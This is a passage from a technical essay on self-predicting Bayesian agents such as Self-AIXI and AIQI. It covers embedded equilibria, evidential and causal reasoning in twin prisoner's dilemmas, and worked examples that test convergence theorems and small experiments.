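But the agent may never get the evidence. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.01 to "the opponent copies me" and 0.99 to "the opponent always defects", with γ = 0.9. As long as it defects, both environments predict the same percepts. Cooperating once to find out is worth

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.75 + 0.9 × (0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.25) = 0.230

which is less than the 0.25 from defecting. Even AIXI would defect forever with these beliefs. An agent with a joint prior can start out with a high weight on facing a copy and cooperate in the first round.

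More generally, an agent with separate beliefs can act as if it had joint ones. Meulemans and colleagues note that a planner certain of the single environment ρ(e | h a) would act exactly like their fully planning agent. They object that this replaces uncertainty about many universes with certainty about one peculiar environment. An agent that explores by Thompson sampling would behave differently with this belief, because it would have only one environment to sample.

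### What joint beliefs converge to

Kalai and Lehrer's players approach a Nash equilibrium, and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives that allow for similarity between agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. In an embedded equilibrium, the true similarities replace these subjective beliefs.

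Embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth provably approach subjective embedded equilibria, up to an error ε. Agents with a fixed planning depth also need the sensible off-policy condition. Approaching an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions.

The subjective version permits cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Two copies may always cooperate, earning 0.75 a round, with each believing that if it defected, the other would too. They may also always defect, earning 0.25 a round, with each believing that if it cooperated, the other would still defect. Nothing the copies observe contradicts these beliefs, because the beliefs are about moves that neither copy makes.

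Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential approach. One is that it makes cooperation possible where causal reasoning doesn't. The other is practical, since current sequence models estimate the probability of a percept conditional on an action and can't easily calculate what would happen if something outside the model set the action. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who constructs cases in which causal reasoners make plans they later reject and evidential reasoners don't.

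### The causal objection

A causal reasoner replies that correlation is often a bad reason to act. Suppose there are two equally likely universes. The agent's reward is 1 in the rich one and 0.5 in the poor one, minus 0.1 if it goes left. It goes left with probability 0.9 in the rich universe and 0.1 in the poor one.

Conditioning on going left raises the probability of the rich universe to 0.9, so the evidential value of left is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. The evidential value of right is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The evidential agent therefore goes left, although left is worth 0.1 less than right in both universes and has no effect on which universe the agent is in. A causal agent keeps the probability of each universe at one half, values left at 0.65 and right at 0.75, and goes right.

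An evidential reasoner can answer that these beliefs are false. In both universes the agent randomises, but the actual agent always goes left. A class with a grain of truth must include universes in which the agent always goes left, and as those gain weight, going left stops giving the agent new information. The agent will also soon learn from its reward which universe it is in. This answer works in the long run, but an agent that faces the choice only once still loses the 0.1.

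Evidential cooperation also has a problem in the long run. Suppose two copies play repeatedly, care only about the current round and have settled on cooperating. We now add random actions like those in Kim and Lee's exploring version of Self-AIXI, which keeps separate beliefs. Each copy then defects by accident with probability 0.01, independently of the other.

Every action now has a probability of at least 0.01, so the agent's forecast of what follows each action has to become accurate. The agent will learn that when one copy defects, the other cooperates 99 per cent of the time, because defections are accidents and the two copies rarely have one in the same round. Defecting is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.9925 and cooperating is worth 0.99 × 0.75 = 0.7425, so both copies will learn to defect.

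In general, if two agents randomise independently, their present moves are independent given the history so far, however similar their programs are. An agent that learns this from experience will reason like a causal decision theorist. So the exploration that corrects self-confirming pessimism also removes the reason to cooperate, unless the copies use the same random numbers. Without exploration, cooperation depends on a belief about what defecting would lead to, which neither copy ever tests.

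### Evidential reasoning with a reflective oracle

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) proposes self-reflective AIXI, an agent that combines joint beliefs, one-step lookahead and a reflective oracle. Like joint AIXI, it applies universal prediction to the whole history, but its hypotheses can query the oracle. They therefore include the agent's own policy, so the failure in the copying environment can't occur on the histories the agent produces.

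With the oracle, the probabilities that joint and separate beliefs give to any history differ by at most a constant factor. A program can take its actions from ζ and its percepts from Self-AIXI's ξ, so the joint mixture dominates the combination of the two. The combination also dominates the joint mixture, because the joint mixture's forecasts of actions form a policy in P and its forecasts of percepts form an environment in M. Wyeth concludes that the choice between joint and separate beliefs is "essentially just an inductive bias". Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its environment, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't part of it.

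This is reassuring about long-run prediction, but a constant factor can reverse a decision. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the joint beliefs give probability 0.475 to each outcome where the players' moves match and 0.025 to each where they differ. Separate beliefs that are equally unsure about both players give 0.25 to all four outcomes. These probabilities differ by at most a factor of ten, but an agent with the joint beliefs values cooperating at 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71 and defecting at 0.29, while an agent with the separate beliefs values them at 0.375 and 0.625. Wyeth expects the joint beliefs to matter in games against copies and suggests choosing a special "cooperative" oracle for them, but hasn't yet studied this.

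Wyeth has the agent look only one step ahead because it might not control its later actions. His example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, is a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to such a room because it always plans to behave properly next time. An agent that predicts its later actions can learn that it will misbehave there.

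We can put the robot in the example with A and B. Suppose radiation at B makes it waste its chance 70 per cent of the time, whatever it intends. Going is then worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the robot should stay at A for 0.5. The same forecast trapped the earlier agent, but for the robot it is correct. A planner, which assumes it will claim, would go and get 0.23 less on average than by staying. Planning further ahead therefore helps an agent that controls its later actions and harms one that doesn't. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off here, which he illustrates with an excellent swimmer who won't jump into the water because they aren't sure they would swim rather than choose to drown.

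If random faults give every action at least some fixed positive probability, and the class contains the true universe, the agent's action values become accurate. Self-reflective AIXI still does not compensate for a fault that always swaps two actions. If it wants the result of "left", it selects "left", and the fault changes this to "right". Wyeth accepts this, arguing that a decision theory should specify which action the agent wants to take if it has control.

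Wyeth also tried to replace the sensible off-policy condition, which he thinks "essentially assumes the conclusion", with a more transparent assumption of self-trust. Under his proposed theorem, an agent that is nearly certain of its true environment and its actual policy is nearly optimal. He has since marked the proof as broken because it ignores the possibility that the agent underestimates actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

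The original agent at A is a counterexample. Suppose we raise the weight of its actual policy, "stay, would claim", from 0.5 to 0.99 and split the remaining 0.01 between the other two policies in the same ratio as before. Going still rules out the actual policy, so going still looks worth 0.27. The agent trusts itself almost completely, yet it stays forever and loses 0.4. Raising the weight to 0.999999 would not change this. A causal reasoner with the same beliefs would expect to claim with probability at least 0.99 and would go.

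An agent that read its own source code would be an extreme case of this, because it would become nearly certain of all its future actions. The universal mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent could still calculate the values of the other actions. But those values would depend entirely on hypotheses that it had almost ruled out. Wyeth leaves open what such an agent would do.

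## Approximating the agent with a class that may omit its policy

An agent that runs on a computer must use a policy class small enough to average over quickly. Its own policy, which averages over the whole class across many simulated futures, is probably too complex to be in that class. If so, the theorems about Self-AIXI don't apply, and the support for such agents comes from experiments and weaker bounds.

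### A self-model made of context trees

Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction by modifying an approximation of AIXI that Joel Veness and others had built a decade earlier. Its percept predictor, context-tree weighting (CTW), treats the history as a string of bits and predicts each bit from the bits just before it. A context tree specifies how many of those earlier bits matter in each case, and CTW averages the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, but a recursive formula gives the exact average of their predictions in time proportional to the depth.

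The other part, Monte Carlo tree search, estimates action values. Each simulation descends a tree of possible futures, favouring actions that did well in earlier simulations. Beyond the tree, it continues with a rollout, in which a default policy chooses the actions. The original agent picks these actions uniformly at random, while the modified agent draws them from a second CTW mixture that learns from the agent's own past actions.

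Both agents ran once in each of five small environments, for 10,000 steps with 500 simulations per decision. They took random actions with a probability that started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.1 per cent a step, which makes about 200 random actions per run. The average rewards below are from the last 2,000 steps, when almost no actions were random.

| Environment | AIXI approximation | With self-model |
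|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues report an advantage for the self-model in the first three environments and no significant difference in the other two. But with only one run per agent, they couldn't measure significance, and a single early accident can affect a whole run. The original agent's zero in the grid is also odd, because a random walk would reach the goal now and then. The agent was doing worse than chance, perhaps because it had a poor model of the environment. The self-model also uses more computation for the same number of simulations, since it adds a CTW forecast to every rollout step.

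The test has little bearing on the convergence theorems, because the modified agent looks more than one step ahead. Its search compares actions at several depths and uses the self-model only where the tree ends, so more simulations can make up for a bad self-model. Catt and colleagues say that the original agent also reaches optimal performance with more data and computation. The results are some evidence that self-prediction reduces the search needed.

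The agent's policy is almost certainly outside its class here, because it depends on random simulations and on statistics from the whole history, while a context tree uses a fixed number of recent bits. This may matter little in such small environments. If good play depends only on recent events, the agent can settle into behavior that a context tree represents well.

A user can test a separate self-model like this one by giving the program a history it would never produce and comparing its action with the self-model's prediction. The agent that stayed at A would fail this test because it would certainly claim at B, whereas its self-model assigned claiming there a probability of 0.3.

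### How much a nearby policy helps

In their list of limitations, Catt and colleagues say that Self-AIXI will still perform well if some policy in P is close to the optimal policy in KL divergence. They don't prove this, but suggest that it would follow from known bounds for Bayesian mixtures.

The natural candidate is the earlier bound that holds without realizability: ζ's total log loss exceeds that of any policy π in P by at most ln(1/ω), where ω is π's prior weight. Averaged over the histories that π_S produces, this becomes

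Σ E[KL(π_S, ζ)] ≤ ln(1/ω) + Σ E[KL(π_S, π)]

where each sum runs over the steps so far and each KL term is the divergence between two forecasts of the next action. The last term is zero if π_S is in P and we choose π = π_S.

Suppose there are two actions, and that π guesses the agent's action correctly on 999 steps out of 1,000, always giving its guess a probability of 0.999. Its divergence from the agent then averages 0.0079 nats a step. If π has a weight of 2^−100, the first term adds 0.0007 nats a step over 100,000 steps. For a deterministic agent, the one-step gain can't exceed ζ's error, so it averages at most 0.0079 + 0.0007 = 0.0086. If the sensible off-policy condition also held with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the average shortfall would be at most about 0.16, plus a negligible term for the end of the run. This bound is weaker than convergence but still useful.

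However, the bound doesn't support the claim as Catt and colleagues state it. They refer to a policy close to the optimal one, but the bound requires a policy close to how the agent actually behaves. ζ learns from the agent's actions, so a nearly optimal policy gains no weight while the agent behaves differently from it.

The bound also does not constrain off-policy forecasts. It weights the error at each history by the probability that the agent produces that history, which is zero after an action the agent never takes. Two policies can have zero divergence and still differ at every history that follows such an action. In one version of the stay-or-go example, P contained an optimal policy at distance zero, and the agent still lost 0.4 forever. The claim is therefore false without a further assumption about off-policy behaviour.

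Random actions help less here than when the agent's policy is in the class. If the agent takes every action with probability at least 0.01, an average error of 0.0079 nats a step allows an error of up to 0.79 nats after one unusual action, which is worse than forecasting with a fair coin. Two unusual actions in a row allow up to 79 nats. When the policy is in the class, the average error shrinks to zero, so these factors of 100 only cause delay, but when it is not, the error may never shrink. As with the lower bounds for slightly misspecified value functions, a small error in the class can permit a large loss.

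If a deterministic agent's policy is in P, its total on-policy prediction loss is finite, so the loss per step must tend to zero. If the loss per step levels off above zero instead, the policy is missing from P. For an agent that randomises, the user first has to subtract the unavoidable loss caused by its randomness. An on-policy loss of zero doesn't rule out bad forecasts off-policy.

### Networks that predict the outcome of search

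MuZero has the same circular structure as Self-AIXI. Its network learns to predict the results of its search, but the search starts from the network's output, so the agent's policy depends on the network trained to predict it. Nobody assumes that the network can represent the search exactly.

The main difference is that Self-AIXI corrects its self-model by only one action, while MuZero's search compares moves at many depths and can correct a bad suggestion several moves ahead before the agent acts. MuZero's network also gets more information from each decision, because it trains on how often the search tried each move and not only on the move the agent chose.

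Meulemans and colleagues also point out that MuZero and its relatives estimate values from past data, assuming the future will resemble it, whereas a self-predicting Bayesian agent estimates them from forecasts, so it can account for the fact that it and others will keep learning.

Search doesn't fully solve the off-policy problem, because the network influences which moves the search tries. If the network gives a good move almost no probability, a search with a few hundred simulations may never try it, and the network then trains on a result that repeats its mistake. To reduce this risk, MuZero adds random noise to the network's probabilities for the current move, but not to those for later moves within the search.

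The usual signs of a poor network are a lasting gap between its suggestions and the search's results, or a large drop in performance when the agent plays without search. A small gap does not prove the network is good, because both the network and the search may have given too little weight to the same move. The user can test for this in selected positions by dividing the search's simulations evenly among the moves and checking whether its choice changes.

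### Predicting returns directly

AIQI, the relative of Self-AIXI for which Kim and Lee first proved their result about random exploration, predicts the return that will follow each action. This single predictor replaces separate models of the agent and its environment, because the return depends on both the environment and the agent's later choices.

AIQI counts only the rewards in the next H steps and rounds the return down to one of M levels. The agent learns each return only after H steps, so it can't train on the most recent ones. It therefore uses N predictors in rotation, with N at least H. If H and N are both 44, the predictor for step 100 receives the history with the returns from steps 12 and 56 inserted. The return from step 56 covers the rewards up to step 99, so it has just become available. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture that updates its weights only on returns.

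At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It computes the probability of each return level after each possible action.
2. It averages the levels to get an estimated value for each action.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1−τ, and otherwise picks one at random.

This method requires no simulated futures, but it does require its own grain of truth, meaning that each predictor's class must contain the true distribution of returns that AIQI's policy produces in the actual environment. Changing the predictors changes the policy, which changes the returns, so this is the same kind of fixed-point condition as having π_S in P. With a reflective oracle, the condition holds if the class contains every return predictor that a program can estimate using the oracle, and if the environment can be estimated in the same way.

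In practice, the condition could be easier or harder to meet than the two it replaces. A return predictor can ignore complicated observations that don't affect reward. But it has to summarise many steps of interaction in one forecast, which may be complicated even when the environment and the policy are both simple.

Kim and Lee prove that if the grain of truth condition holds, AIQI's shortfall from the true optimum eventually stays within any chosen tolerance ε, with probability 1. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, their theorem requires τ to be at most 0.001, at least 1,000 return levels, a horizon of at least 66 steps and at least 104 predictors. If several such agents interact and each has a grain of truth about the others, they approach a Nash equilibrium to within ε.

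The theorem gives no guarantee for a class that is slightly wrong. With these settings and two actions, the proof's bound applies only once the error in the predicted probability of any future event is below about 10^−129. This threshold is not a problem if the error shrinks to zero, but any realistic permanent error is far above it.

AIQI can also fail when it learns from another policy's record. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, an episode gives a reward of 1 if the agent chooses action 1 at every step, 0 if it starts with action 1 and later deviates, and slightly less than 1/3 if it starts with any other action. The policy that produced the record completes the sequence only about one time in six after starting it. AIQI therefore learns that the expected reward, before discounting, is about 1/6 after starting with action 1 and about 1/3 after starting with any other action. As a result,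 it avoids the optimal first action, whereas AIXI would plan the whole sequence.

Kim and Lee also built a version of AIQI with CTW predictors and compared it with the AIXI approximation in biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn Poker and the 4×4 Grid, using eight random seeds. AIQI did better in all three on a limited computational budget, largely because it chooses actions without search. Since AIQI ran for 100,000 steps and the AIXI approximation ran for 10,000, with 200 simulations per decision (40 in the grid), AIQI's main advantage is in reward per second of computing.

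The experiments don't test the theorem, because it requires N to be larger than H and Kim and Lee set N equal to H. They used nine return levels in two environments and 13 in the third. With nine levels, the theorem would apply only for a tolerance above 1, which every policy meets.

A user can compare each of AIQI's forecasts with the actual return H steps later. Returns that are consistently higher than forecast after random actions suggest that the agent is undervaluing actions it normally avoids. The comparison doesn't show whether the agent has misjudged the environment or its own later behaviour. Catt and colleagues' argument that people could inspect the self-model separately does not apply to AIQI.

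### Sequence models that predict themselves

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk, Meulemans and colleagues (2026) put self-prediction into a small neural network. They describe their agent as a practical approximation of embedded Bayesian agents. It plays the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. In each round, both players get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

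A recurrent network with a 128-dimensional hidden state learns to predict the agent's observations, rewards and actions from the history. To estimate the value of a move, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds, with the network generating both its own later moves and its opponent's. It then chooses its move with probability

π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) exp(β Q(h, a))

where p is the network's forecast of the agent's own move, Q is the estimated value and β is 0.01. The agent collects 20,000 games in this way, adds them to all its earlier data and trains a new network from scratch. It does this 30 times.

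This agent shifts gradually toward higher-valued actions, whereas Self-AIXI would switch immediately to the highest-valued one. A 15-point advantage in value raises an action's odds relative to another by a factor of only e^0.15, or about 1.16, so the self-model never falls far behind the policy it is predicting.

The agents learned to cooperate when half their games were against each other and half against simple random strategies that depend only on the previous round. They learned to defect if they were told which opponent they faced, or if they never played against the simple strategies. Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation through extortion. An agent that has to work out its opponent's strategy during the game also adapts to it, and an opponent can exploit this by rewarding it for cooperating on unfair terms. When two such agents try to exploit each other, each pushes the other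 towards cooperation.

This differs from the evidential reasoning that leads exact copies to cooperate, and it doesn't depend on a self-model. Advantage actor-critic, a standard learning method with no model of its own future actions, also reached cooperation in the mixed population. In one follow-up test, two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other. The self-predicting agents were more stable in this test, while some of the actor-critic pairs eventually went back to defecting. The experiment shows that a self-predicting network can learn good behaviour in a small game, but not that self-prediction was the reason.

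The paper's theory doesn't assume that the network can represent the truth. Weis and colleagues call it a predictive equilibrium when each agent's model is the best predictor in its class of the data that the agents' resulting policies produce. They prove that such an equilibrium exists if agents can randomise over models. They also prove that a local version exists, in which no small change to a network's parameters would improve its predictions to first order. Both proofs need continuity assumptions.

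The existence of an equilibrium guarantees little about how well the agent plays. If the class contains only one model, that model is the best in its class by definition, so there is an equilibrium however badly the agent plays. The paper's result connecting equilibrium with optimal behaviour requires perfect predictions on-policy, which again requires realizability. Even then, the proof shows only that some beliefs about untried actions would justify the policy. In the proof, those beliefs are that an untried action leads to the lowest possible reward forever.

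The trained network may assign quite different probabilities. At A, a network that gives staying a probability of 1 predicts the agent perfectly. The update multiplies the probability of going by a positive number, so that probability stays at zero even if the estimated value of going in the simulations is 0.9. A real network would give going a small positive probability, but at β = 0.01 that probability might take a very long time to recover.

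This formula also provides a test, because at a perfect equilibrium every action the agent sometimes takes must have the same estimated value. If the estimates still differ after training has settled, the network has not incorporated its own improvements. Another test is to force an unusual move and compare the next 15 real rounds with the simulated ones.

Meulemans and colleagues see a transformer trained on data from interacting agents as a practical counterpart of their ideal predictor. The transformer can forecast agents that predict one another, and it doesn't need to simulate an endless chain of predictions to do so. They suggest that written reasoning may improve an imperfect model's forecasts by adding computation, though it adds no new information. An ideal Bayesian predictor would gain nothing from it. So if a model's forecasts of its own actions change substantially after it reasons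 about them, its first forecasts were not close to the ideal.

### Hypotheses that leave some questions open

A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything the agent might observe, so an agent smaller than its world can't expect to have a true one. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, relaxes this requirement. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the actual environment matches any member of the set. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected return over the set is highest.

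Suppose going left always gives a reward of 1 on odd-numbered steps, while something too complicated to model determines the rewards on even-numbered steps. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the rewards on odd steps and allow any rewards on even ones. With γ = 0.9, going left on every odd step guarantees a return of at least 0.1 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.526 from the start. If the hypothesis is true, the agent's expected return can't be lower, because the agent took the minimum over a set of environments that includes the actual one.

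An agent with several such hypotheses has to learn which are true. If the class of hypotheses is learnable, the theory aims to guarantee that a sufficiently patient agent's return nearly matches the best worst-case return under any true hypothesis. This guarantee is weaker than approaching the optimum in the actual environment. In the example, the agent might get nothing on even steps when a better policy could have earned 1. The theory also still requires a weak form of realizability, in that at least one of the agent's sets must contain the actual environment.

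If the agent updated each distribution separately by Bayes' rule and then took the worst case again, it might abandon a plan that was best at the start. The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by also tracking the reward each distribution would have given in the histories that didn't occur. The agent can then choose a whole policy at the start and have no reason to depart from it later, so it doesn't need to forecast its own actions. But it has to plan over complete policies, which Self-AIXI was designed to avoid.

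Using sets for the self-model while keeping one-step lookahead could make the problem worse. If the agent at A allowed for any behaviour at B, its worst case would be that it wastes the chance, so it would value going at 0 instead of 0.27. Caution about the environment protects the agent from things it can't control, but when the agent is equally cautious about its own later choices, it gives up rewards it could have secured.

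Average returns can reveal errors in a set. If they fall below the guaranteed level by more than chance would explain, the set is too narrow and leaves out what is actually happening. If they stay far above that level, the set is probably too wide, and the agent may be passing up good options to guard against events, or choices of its own, that never occur.
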